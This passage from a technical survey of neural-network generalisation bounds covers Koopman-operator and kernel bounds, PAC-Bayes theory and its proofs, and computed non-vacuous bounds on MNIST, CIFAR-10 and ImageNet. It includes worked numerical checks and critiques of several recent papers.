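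The choice of function space restricts which activations can be used. An activation needs bounded derivatives up to order s, which means more than 160 derivatives at width 320, and an inverse that stretches distances by at most a constant factor. ReLU fails the first condition, and tanh and the sigmoid fail the second. Even for activations that qualify, the norm of K_σ is hard to calculate when s is large. The bound is also infinite if a weight matrix is singular, though the modified networks described in the paper avoid this.

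### A kernel on the parameters

Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?*, return to L² and solve the problem of point values by smoothing the network. They replace f(x) by its average under a Gaussian centred at x:

F_c(θ, x) = ∫ f_θ(y) p_{c,x}(y) dy, with p_{c,x}(y) = (c/π)^(d/2) exp(−c‖y − x‖²),

where θ stands for all the weights. A larger c means a narrower Gaussian, and F_c approaches the original network as c grows. The smoothed value is the L² inner product ⟨f_θ, p_{c,x}⟩. The proof then has three steps.

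1. Define a kernel on parameter settings, k(θ, θ′) = ⟨f_θ, f_θ′⟩. Two settings are similar if they give similar functions.
2. Map each function h in the closed span of the networks to the function θ ↦ ⟨f_θ, h⟩. This map is an isometry onto the RKHS of k, meaning that it preserves norms. If p_{c,x} lies in the span, the map sends it to F_c(·, x), so an input x becomes a function and a parameter setting becomes the point at which we evaluate it.
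3. Apply the reproducing property and Cauchy–Schwarz, as in the basic kernel bound. This leaves the length of a random signed sum of the n Gaussians, which is on average at most √n·‖p_{c,x}‖.

For networks whose layers never narrow and whose weight matrices lose no information, the result is

Rad(F_c) ≤ (‖p_c‖·‖v‖/√n) · Πⱼ 1/det(WⱼᵀWⱼ)^(1/4) · (norms of the K_σ) · (ratios αⱼ),

where ‖p_c‖ is the norm of the Gaussian, which is the same for every x. For square matrices det(WᵀW)^(1/4) is just |det W|^(1/2). The ratio αⱼ compares the size of a function on the image of Wⱼ with its size on a surrounding region of full dimension. The power ‖W‖ˢ has disappeared, the data may lie in a bounded region, and the theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero).

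A layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some directions to zero. A further version of the bound takes the determinant over the remaining directions only, and this bound grows with the volume that the data region occupies along the lost directions.

The RKHS on parameters isn't strictly necessary. Because F_c(θ, x) is already an inner product in L², Cauchy–Schwarz gives the same bound there directly, without assuming that p_{c,x} lies in the span. The inner product of two of the Gaussians is

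⟨p_{c,x}, p_{c,x′}⟩ = (c/2π)^(d/2) exp(−c‖x − x′‖²/2),

so the theorem amounts to the trace bound for a Gaussian kernel, with ‖f_θ‖ in place of the RKHS norm B. The new part is the estimate of ‖f_θ‖ from determinants.

### What the smoothing costs

Setting x = x′ in this formula gives ‖p_c‖² = (c/2π)^(d/2). The paper prints (2c/π)^(d/2), which is 2ᵈ times too large. The proof needs the norm, not its square, so the correct constant is (c/2π)^(d/4), but the theorem uses the printed expression without taking the square root. For c above π/8, the printed bound holds but is looser than necessary. For c below π/8, the printed constant is too small.

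Either way the constant is exponential in the input dimension. Averaging under p_{c,x} is the same as adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/√(2c) to every coordinate. For noise of 0.1, c is 50, and the correct constant is only 4.7 in three dimensions. For MNIST, with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, it is very different:

| Noise per pixel | Typical distance moved | Correct constant | Printed constant | Correct constant × norm of f |
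|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 10⁻⁹⁷ | 10⁴¹ | 10¹³⁹ |
| 0.28 | 7.9 | 1 | 10²³⁶ | 10¹⁶⁹ |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 10⁵⁹ | 10³⁵³ | 10¹⁹³ |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 10¹⁷⁷ | 10⁵⁸⁹ | 10²⁵⁷ |

An MNIST image has a length of about 9, and noise of 0.28 per pixel moves it almost that far. At this noise level the correct constant is 1, but the bound multiplies it by the norm of f. Most MNIST pixels are 0, at the edge of the range, so noise pushes each of them outside the range half the time. The function f must therefore be defined beyond that range, or the average loses nearly all its weight. The last column assumes that f has size 1 on a cube that extends three standard deviations beyond the range on each side. The norm of f is then the square root of the cube's volume.

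The product stays above 10⁸⁹ at every noise level. Large determinants can't make the bound useful, because the product of operator norms is never smaller than ‖f‖. The same problem affects a classifier that ends in a softmax. Its ten outputs add up to 1 at every input, so at least one of them has a norm no less than a tenth of the value assumed here. The bound is therefore vacuous for such a classifier on MNIST, however well conditioned its weights are.

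### Determinants against the other factors

Hashimoto and colleagues point out that large determinants can increase other factors in the bound. With tanh, larger weights push the signal into the flat parts of the curve, where the inverse function is steep and the norm of K_σ is large. With leaky ReLU, larger weights enlarge the region on which v acts, which increases ‖v‖.

For example, a network with one input between −1 and 1, one tanh neuron of weight w and a constant final function v = 1 always outputs 1, so its norm is √2 ≈ 1.41 whatever w is. As w goes from 0.1 to 3, the determinant factor 1/√w falls from 3.2 to 0.58, but the activation factor cosh w rises from 1.0 to 10.1. The estimate is the product of these two factors and ‖v‖, and it rises from 1.42 to 8.2. For 100 such neurons side by side with w = 3, the estimate exceeds the true norm by a factor of about 10⁷⁶.

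Leaky ReLU has a similar problem. Its operator norm at width m can reach a^(−m/2), because a function concentrated where all the inputs are negative gets stretched by 1/a in every direction. With a = 0.1 and 1,024 neurons, the norm can reach 10⁵¹².

The theorem doesn't apply to exact ReLU, where the slope a is zero. ReLU maps every negative x to 0. If h is a narrow spike at 0, then h(relu(x)) equals the spike's height at every negative x, so the operator can increase the norm without limit. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that a weighted Koopman operator might solve this, but leave it to future work.

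### The experiments

The first experiment trains a small tanh network, with layers of three and six neurons, on a regression task with 1,000 training points in the cube [−1, 1]³ and the target exp(−‖2x − 1‖²). In three runs, the weight-dependent part of the bound and the generalisation error fell together during training. But the training objective penalised this part of the bound, so it would probably have fallen anyway. A comparison between separately trained networks, or between true and random labels, would have been a stronger test.

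The other two experiments train on 1,000 MNIST images with a regulariser derived from the bound. A four-layer network with hidden widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 2,048 reached higher test accuracy with the new regulariser than with the one based on the 2023 bound. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better with a regulariser of this kind than without one. The penalties are sums of simple substitutes for the factors in the bound, such as spectral norms and 1/(1 + det(WᵀW)^(1/4)). The results suggest that well-conditioned weights and unsaturated activations help when data are scarce, but a useful penalty needn't come from a tight bound. The paper gives no numerical value for the bound on any trained network.

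### Several outputs and deep kernel methods

Two papers from December 2025 extend the approach to networks with several outputs, such as one for each of several related tasks. *On the Koopman-Based Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Deep Learning* (Mohammadigohari, Di Fatta and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 2023 bound. It uses a matrix-valued kernel k(x, x′)M, where the matrix M describes how the outputs are related, and a random sign for every output of every example. The resulting bound keeps the determinant factors and gains a factor that depends on the trace of M.

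The same group's follow-up, *Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (2025), has the full trace as this factor. Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning*, derive the square root of the trace. For ten unrelated outputs, M is the identity matrix, so the factor drops from 10 to about 3.2.

Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta also show how much the bound depends on the choice of norm. If we measure a function of one variable by its slope, ‖h‖² = ∫ h′(x)² dx, then multiplying the input by w changes the norm by a factor of |w|^(1/2), whereas in L² the factor is 1/|w|^(1/2). Larger weights therefore raise the slope-norm bound but lower the L² bound. Their theorem for the slope norm covers only single-neuron layers with no biases and weights of at most 1 in absolute value.

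*Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* also treats deep kernel methods, in which every layer is a function from a vector-valued RKHS. It replaces the Koopman operator with the Perron–Frobenius operator P_f, which carries the feature vector of an input x to the feature vector of f(x) in the next layer's space. For layers f₁, …, f_L,

Rad(F) ≤ (1/n) · sup ‖P_{f_{L−1}} ⋯ P_{f₁}‖ · ‖f_L‖ · √(Σᵢ trace K₁(xᵢ, xᵢ)),

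where K₁ is the first layer's kernel. The operator norm counts only directions spanned by the training features. With one layer there are no operators, and for a single output this is the trace bound again. The sum has n terms, so for fixed norms the bound shrinks like 1/√n. For kernels of the form k(x, x′)M, however, the paper prints a version that shrinks like 1/n. This version lacks a factor of √n and is 100 times too small at n = 10,000.

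The operator norm is large when a layer separates inputs that are similar under the previous kernel. For the Gaussian kernel at the points 0, 1 and 2, a layer that moves the three points far apart has an operator norm of 2.2. With many closely spaced inputs, the kernel matrix has tiny eigenvalues, and the same kind of separation gives a far larger norm. The paper contains no experiments and leaves testing the framework on robust and quantile regression to future work.

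## The PAC-Bayes bound and its link to kernels

Norm and determinant bounds sort networks into classes and treat every member of a class alike. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, instead spreads probability over all weight settings before training. The guarantee is better for networks that already had a good share of that probability. Whoever applies the theorem fixes a first distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data. A second one, the posterior Q, describes the result of training and may depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The cost of moving from P to Q is the KL divergence

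KL(Q‖P) = average over w drawn from Q of ln(q(w)/p(w)),

where q and p are the densities. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability one in a million, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8.

### The theorem in two forms

Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the population risk and the empirical risk, averaged over weights drawn from Q. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, build on a version by Andreas Maurer. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

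kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ C, where C = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Here kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns this into the simpler square-root form

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(C/2).

The kl form is much tighter when the training error is small. With KL = 5,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, C is 0.083. At a training error of 2%, the square-root form bounds the population error by 22.4%, and solving the kl form numerically gives 13.4%. At zero training error, the bounds are 20.4% and 8.0%. The kl bound is then 1 − e^(−C), because kl(0‖R) = −ln(1 − R). García-Pérez and colleagues also prove the explicit bound R̂(Q) + C + √(2R̂(Q)C), which is 16.1% at 2% training error. Explicit bounds like this are useful as training objectives.

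The theorem covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, not the single network that training returns. The prior P also cannot depend on the data used to compute the bound. One can choose P with part of the data and compute the bound on the rest, but García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 this amounts to an ordinary train-test split. In earlier experiments with such priors, the posterior hardly moved from the prior.

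### Proof

The proof applies an exponential average to the function h(w) = n·kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)).

1. **Change of measure.** For any function h and any Q, E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^h]. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since ln E_P[e^h] = ln E_Q[e^h·p/q] ≥ E_Q[h − ln(q/p)] when P and Q have the same support.
2. **Exponential moment.** For fixed weights w, R̂(w) is an average of n independent losses with mean R(w), and Maurer proved that the average of e^h over training sets is at most 2√n. Averaging over w drawn from P doesn't change this limit. Swapping the two averages is allowed only because P doesn't depend on the training set.
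3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E_P[e^h] ≤ 2√n/δ.

Together the steps give E_Q[n·kl(R̂(w)‖R(w))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Since kl is convex, moving the average over Q inside it cannot increase the left side, which gives the theorem. The random event in step 3 doesn't involve Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once without a union bound.

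### Gaussian noise and flat minima

The usual choice is normal noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. The prior is centred at w₀, for instance the initial weights, and the posterior at the trained weights w. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

For weights that have moved a distance of 10 and n = 60,000:

| Noise σ | KL | √(KL/2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 55,556 | 0.68 |
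| 0.01 | 500,000 | 2.0 |

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the training error. With a million weights and σ = 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 100, ten times the distance the weights moved in training, and the network must still have a low training error with this noise added. Reducing only the posterior's noise doesn't help, because if its standard deviation is half the prior's, the divergence grows by 0.32 per weight, or 318,000 for a million weights.

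More noise therefore lowers the KL term and raises the training error. The best compromise depends on how flat the minimum is, that is, how slowly the loss rises around w. For a smooth loss whose matrix of second derivatives is H, the noise raises the average training loss by about σ²·trace(H)/2. With the distance and sample size above, a trace of 10 gives a best σ of 0.13, and the added loss and the KL term sum to 0.24. A trace of 1,000 gives σ = 0.027 and a vacuous sum of 1.12. (The prior contains σ, so choosing σ after training needs a union bound over a grid.)

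### The kernel machine as a special case

A kernel machine is linear in its features, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. If the prior draws every component of w from a standard normal distribution, the random function f is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any n inputs are jointly normal, here with mean zero and covariance K, the kernel matrix. Let the posterior be the same noise around c·f, where f is now the interpolating function of smallest norm and c is a positive number. The distance in feature space is the RKHS norm, so

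KL(Q‖P) = c²·yᵀK⁻¹y/2.

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y thus controls both the Rademacher bound and the PAC-Bayes bound. In the earlier example, with n = 10,000, k(x, x) = 1, labels of ±1 and yᵀK⁻¹y = 10, the Rademacher bound on the error was 10% at δ = 0.05. For c = 3, the KL is 45. Every training output is 3 away from zero on the correct side, with noise of standard deviation 1, so R̂(Q) is 0.13%. The kl form then gives R(Q) ≤ 0.9%.

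The randomness is easy to remove. The noise is symmetric around c·f(x), so if f errs at x, the noisy function errs there at least half the time. The error rate of f is therefore at most 2R(Q), or 1.9%. This is a fifth of the Rademacher bound, because the kl form contains C itself instead of its square root when the training error is near zero. The PAC-Bayes bound is also vacuous if the kernel is zero between different inputs.

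### The probability of the training labels

A wide network with random weights is also nearly a Gaussian process. Its output is a sum of many independent contributions, one per neuron in the last hidden layer, so the central limit theorem applies as the width grows. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is the average product of a neuron's activations at those inputs. This covariance is a kernel that describes the network before training, whereas the NTK describes how training changes it.

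Let P(S) be the probability that a random function from this prior gives every training input its correct label. Take as posterior the prior conditioned on that event. Its training error is zero and its KL is exactly ln(1/P(S)), the smallest possible for any posterior without training errors. The kl form becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n).

P(S) is also called the marginal likelihood. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) analyse a bound of this kind in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound still guarantees an error rate of at most 10% when P(S) is as small as 10⁻⁴⁵⁴. For ten classes with random labels, ln(1/P(S)) is on average at least n·ln 10, because the probabilities of all 10ⁿ labellings add up to 1. The bound is then at least 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

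According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), which builds on this work, the bound performed "remarkably well" across datasets of different complexity, architectures and training-set sizes. According to the same study, the bound isn't accurate enough to explain smaller differences, such as those between optimiser settings. It also doesn't capture the effect of an "attack set", a group of wrongly labelled examples added to the training data to push the network towards a solution that fits S but generalises badly. The attack set increases the error on new data but doesn't change P(S).

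The calculation involves several approximations:

- It replaces the finite network with its infinite-width limit.
- There is no practical exact formula for the probability that thousands of correlated normal variables all have the right signs, so P(S) has to be estimated. An estimate that is too high makes the computed value smaller than the true bound.
- The theorem concerns a function drawn from the conditioned prior. Applying it to a trained network assumes that gradient descent finds functions about as often as that draw would.

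The problem of the signs disappears if one treats the labels as real numbers with noise of variance s². The negative logarithm of their density is then

½yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(K + s²I) + (n/2) ln 2π,

and the first term is again the quadratic form of the kernel bounds, now with a ridge. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* cites a proof by Germain and colleagues (2016) that, for bounded likelihoods, some PAC-Bayes bounds improve whenever the marginal likelihood rises. But the same 2022 paper finds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood, and to generalisation itself.

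### Training a wide network on the bound

With σ fixed, the KL term is a penalty on the squared distance from the initial weights. In the lazy regime, we can solve the resulting training problem exactly. Add (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and suppose that the network's initial output is zero. If Θ is the NTK matrix and ŷ the vector of training outputs, then

dŷ/dt = −Θ(ŷ − y) − λŷ.

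With the penalty, training ends at ŷ = Θ(Θ + λI)⁻¹y, which is kernel ridge regression. Clerico and Guedj study this type of training in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training* (2023). The weights move a squared distance of at most yᵀΘ⁻¹y, which gives an upper bound on the KL divergence that can be computed before training.

On two classes of CIFAR-10, the formula of Arora and colleagues had a value of 0.6 at n = 10,000, which corresponds to yᵀH∞⁻¹y of about 1,800. Putting this into the kl form with c = 1.3 gives error bounds of about 0.23 for the noisy kernel machine and 0.45 for the noiseless one, both below the 50% error of guessing. These bounds are for the kernel machine, and a real network with noisy weights stays close to its linear approximation only if the noise is small compared with the initial weights, because noise also switches neurons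 on and off.

### Removing the randomness from a deep network

In a deep network, noise in the weights doesn't move the output symmetrically, so doubling the error isn't enough. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use the margin instead. Suppose that with probability at least ½ the noise changes no score by γ/4 or more, at any possible input. Keep only the noise for which this is true. It changes every margin by less than γ/2, so:

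- if the noiseless network errs on a new example, the noisy network's margin there is below γ/2;
- if the noisy network's margin on a training example is below γ/2, the noiseless network's margin is below γ.

Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the event "margin below γ/2" therefore bounds the noiseless network's error rate by

(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

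The remaining task is to find how much noise the network tolerates. For a ReLU network with inputs of length at most B, weight matrices Wⱼ and perturbations Uⱼ with ‖Uⱼ‖ ≤ ‖Wⱼ‖/L, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the output changes by at most

e·B · (Πⱼ‖Wⱼ‖) · Σⱼ ‖Uⱼ‖/‖Wⱼ‖,

where the norms are spectral. The factor e arises because (1 + 1/L)ᴸ is below e. A random m by m matrix with entries of standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of order σ√m, up to a logarithm. This determines the largest σ that keeps the change below γ/4. With a prior centred at zero, the KL is Σⱼ Fⱼ²/(2σ²), where Fⱼ is the Frobenius norm of layer j, and the complexity term is of order

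√( B²L²m ln(Lm) · Πⱼ‖Wⱼ‖² · Σⱼ(Fⱼ²/‖Wⱼ‖²) / (γ²n) ).

Because σ depends on the trained weights, Neyshabur and colleagues also need a union bound over a grid.

On the hypothetical five-layer network of width 320, this expression without the logarithm is about 23, the same as the covering-number bound. The constants in the proof limit the noise to σ = 0.000056, a thousandth of a typical weight, which makes the KL about 2.5 × 10¹¹ and the bound about 8,200. Removing the randomness loosens the bound mostly because the noise must be harmless at every possible input.

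### Noise that depends on the direction

Equal noise on every weight is wasteful if the output is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise have covariance σ²V and look for the best V. They describe the sensitivity by a matrix A such that adding u to the weights changes no output by more than ‖Au‖ at any input. Minimising an upper limit on the KL gives

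V = (I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²)·AᵀA)⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05,

so the noise is smaller in sensitive directions.

If A treats all directions within a layer alike, the factor m ln(Lm) in the previous bound becomes m², which makes the bound more than six times as large at width 320 and depth 5. If A instead has low rank, with only as many sensitive directions per layer as the network has outputs, the factor becomes the number of outputs. With ten outputs, the expression for the five-layer network falls from 64, its value with the factor m ln(Lm), to about 4.

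That improvement rests on an assumption that ordinary networks don't meet. If A has rank ten in a layer, the assumption requires thousands of directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output at any input. Even a single linear layer f(x) = Wx violates this, since any change to W alters the output for some x. Yi and colleagues say that each bound is valid only for networks whose sensitivity matches the chosen A, and that other networks need the looser version. Convolutional layers suit the bound more naturally, because a filter with k shared weights has only k directions to perturb. The paper's main text contains no experiments.

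### The exact cost of removing the noise

A different approach works with the loss itself and needs no margins. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an identity. If w̄ is the mean of Q, then

R(w̄) − R̂(w̄) = [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [(R(w̄) − R(Q)) − (R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q))].

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first bracket. The second is the exact correction for replacing the random network with the mean one. It is the difference between the noise's effect on the loss on new data and its effect on the training loss, so it is zero when the noise raises both losses equally.

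For normal noise and weights of length at most ρ, they bound the penalty for removing the noise by a term of order ρσ/√n, multiplied by a measure of flatness on the training set, plus a term of order σ²/√n. The flatness measure uses first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Both terms vanish as n grows, unlike the residual term in an earlier margin-based method by Banerjee and colleagues. A larger σ increases the penalty but reduces the KL. The empirical term can also be the loss that training minimises. However, the theorem requires a smooth loss and smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and the leading term contains an unspecified constant.

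Lemire Paquin and colleagues also describe a weaker, "disintegrated" guarantee. It covers one network drawn from Q, with high probability over both the draw and the training set.

### Different weights, same function

Like weight norms, the KL divergence can differ between weight settings that represent the same function. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the example f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by 100 and dividing w₂ by 100 leaves f unchanged. But this rescaling raises the KL from 1 to 9,999 if both weights start at 1, the prior is standard normal, and the posterior is centred at the weights with standard deviations equal to their absolute values. The same rescaling can make a flat minimum look sharp, so we can infer little about the function from flatness alone.

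The theorem still holds if we measure the divergence after mapping the weights to any representation that determines the network's function. By the data processing inequality, such a mapping never increases the divergence. For ReLU networks, one suitable representation is the products of the weights along every path through the network, together with the signs of the weights. Nobody has a practical way to compute the divergence for this representation, because products of normal variables aren't normal and different paths share weights.

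Rouchouse and colleagues therefore keep the KL divergence between weight distributions and minimise it over all rescalings of the hidden neurons. They prove that, for a normal prior centred at zero, there is one best rescaling, and that adjusting one neuron at a time with an explicit formula converges to it. The minimisation needs no further union bound because the theorem already covers every posterior. On fully connected MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights, it typically cut the KL divergence by a factor of four and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

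Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove that the KL splits exactly into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = KL between the distributions over functions + average KL among the weights that give the same function.

The risks depend only on the functions, so the second part only loosens the bound. It is zero if, for each function, the posterior spreads its probability over the equivalent weights exactly as the prior does. How much this lowers the KL depends on the symmetry. Reordering 1,024 hidden neurons doesn't change the function, and spreading the posterior over all 1,024! orderings lowers the KL by at most ln(1,024!), or about 6,078. At the noise level of 0.03 in the table above, a reduction of that size would lower the bound's main term only from 0.68 to 0.64.

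*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) places the prior on the data distribution instead of the weights. It uses a Dirichlet process, a random probability distribution that mixes a fixed base distribution with the observed examples. Training a network on a random draw from the process gives random weights. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the posterior and prior over weights is at most the KL divergence between the Dirichlet processes after and before seeing the data, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. Vashishtha calculates the divergence between the Dirichlet processes after dividing the inputs into 256 cells, and reports an error bound of 8.8% for a convolutional MNIST network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.8%.

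But the certificates don't follow from the theorem. The proof needs an upper bound on the divergence between the processes, and dividing the inputs into cells gives only a lower bound. With a continuous base distribution, the full divergence is infinite, because a draw from the updated process gives positive probability to the exact training images and a draw from the original one never does. In each of the six MNIST results, the certificate is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points. The added amount depends only on how many images fall into each cell, so it would be the same for random labels. A network that had memorised random labels would receive a certificate of about 9%, although its true error would be 90%.

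## Bounds that have been computed for trained networks

McAllester's theorem was nearly twenty years old when Dziugaite and Roy (2017) first used it to compute an informative bound for a network with far more weights than training examples. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, they used an optimiser to search for the posterior. John Langford and Rich Caruana had computed similar bounds around 2001 for networks with two hidden neurons, by testing how much noise each weight could tolerate on its own. That test is not very informative for a large network, because hardly any single weight matters on its own.

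### Random weights on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected ReLU networks in the usual way to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST training images. They then gave each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the means and variances with 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior at the random initial weights and chose its variance from a grid. They computed the final bounds with the kl form, estimating the training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights.

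| Network | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, random weights | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 3 hidden layers of 600 | 1.2 million | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 hidden layers of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | above 100% |

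In the first row, the KL divergence is 0.094 per example and the random-weight network has a training error of 2.8%. From these, the kl form of the bound gives an error of at most 16.1%. The bound is only six percentage points higher for a network with five times as many weights. Training on random labels makes the KL divergence 39 times larger, so the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. But the bound applies to the random-weight network, whose error rate on new images is about twice that of the network found by ordinary training.

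### Counting the bits in a network

The PAC-Bayes theorem also applies to a posterior that puts all its probability on one network, as long as that network has nonzero probability under the prior. Any method of encoding networks as bit strings defines such a prior.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code in which no network's string is the beginning of another's. If b(f) is the length of f's string, the numbers 2^(−b(f)) add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.
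2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each network f with failure probability δ·2^(−b(f)). These probabilities add up to at most δ.
3. The logarithm of 1/(δ·2^(−b)) is b ln 2 + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f that the code can describe satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((b(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n).

Unless the description is very short, the gap is therefore at most about √(b ln 2/2n). The number of weights affects this bound only through b, the length of the string in bits. The code can use anything fixed in advance, such as the architecture, the random seed and the decompression program. In PAC-Bayes terms, the KL divergence is b ln 2, so the tighter kl form of the bound also applies.

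With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root form of the bound guarantees a generalisation gap of at most 10 percentage points only if the complexity term is no more than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

### Compressed networks on MNIST and ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression methods developed to fit networks onto small devices. Their first example is LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on MNIST's 60,000 images. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights and stored each remaining weight as a 4-bit index into a table of 16 values. Including the positions of these weights, the description took 8.1 KB (1 KB is 8,192 bits).

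They then added noise to the surviving weights, too little to harm the predictions. If many nearby networks are equally good, it takes fewer bits to specify one of them, and this adjustment brought the effective size down to 6.23 KB. The bound then follows in a few steps:

- 6.23 KB is 51,036 bits, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a KL of about 35,400.
- Dividing by 60,000 gives 0.59 per image.
- At zero training error, the kl form gives 1 − e^(−0.59) = 44.5%, and the square-root form gives 54%.

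Zhou and colleagues report a bound of 46%, using a theorem by Olivier Catoni that is about as tight as the kl form. Without the noise adjustment, the same calculation gives 53.5%.

On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 KB. The pruned network had a validation error of 40%, and the certified network, with its noisy weights, had a training error of 35%. The KL is 1.55 per image, so the square-root form gives a bound of 123%, while the kl form gives 96.5%, which is the bound they report. Guessing among 1,000 classes has an error rate of 99.9%, so the reported bound is barely informative. They estimate that an effective size of 30 KB would make the bound sharp. At that size, the kl form would give about 32% for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error.

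### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the descriptions much shorter by restricting training itself. They write the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a random matrix with D rows and only k columns, and training changes only the k numbers in w. A random seed generates θ₀ and P, so the description needs to contain only w. They round each entry of w to one of a few levels, which they learn during training, and use shorter codes for the more common levels. With 1,000 entries, 8 levels and an average of 2.5 bits per entry, the total is about 2,700 bits, including the table of levels and their frequencies. Trying several values of k and keeping the best costs at most log₂ D more bits, or 20 for a million weights.

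For MNIST, the subspace method gave a description of 0.38 KB and a bound of 11.6%, compared with 47.9% for pruning. For CIFAR-10, it gave 1.2 KB and 58.2%. For ImageNet, the description of MobileViT, a small vision network, took 46.3 KB, and the bound was 93.5% in the paper's tables and 94.1% in its text.

These networks are less accurate because their descriptions are so short. On MNIST, a size of 0.38 KB and a bound of 11.6% imply a training error of about 4% under the kl form of the bound. The same calculation gives about a third on CIFAR-10 and nearly three quarters on ImageNet. The certified CIFAR-10 network is therefore much less accurate than networks used in practice.

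The method works better as a way of studying generalisation. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%. They also prove that this must happen, because few strings of random labels have a description much shorter than themselves, and a network with a short description that fitted the labels would provide one. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way made convolutional networks harder to compress than fully connected ones, although they are usually easier. Full-batch gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent gave almost the same bounds on MNIST, 11.2% and 11.55%, which suggests that the randomness of the training steps isn't essential to generalisation. However, the bounds are lower for smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalise better.

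### Priors trained on part of the data

The prior may depend on any data left out of the bound, so one can train a network on half of the examples, centre the prior at its weights, continue training on all the examples, and compute the bound on the other half. The bound then divides the KL by half as many examples, so the KL has to fall by more than half for this to help.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a useful bound can require a prior that depends on some of the training data. For a version of the theorem that is linear in the KL divergence, the fixed prior that gives the tightest bound on average is the posterior averaged over all possible training sets, and computing it requires knowing the data distribution. In the paper's example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples with a shrinking step size, so noise in the early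 examples has a lasting effect on the weights. Even the ideal fixed prior gives an error bound above 100%, while a prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives about 15%.

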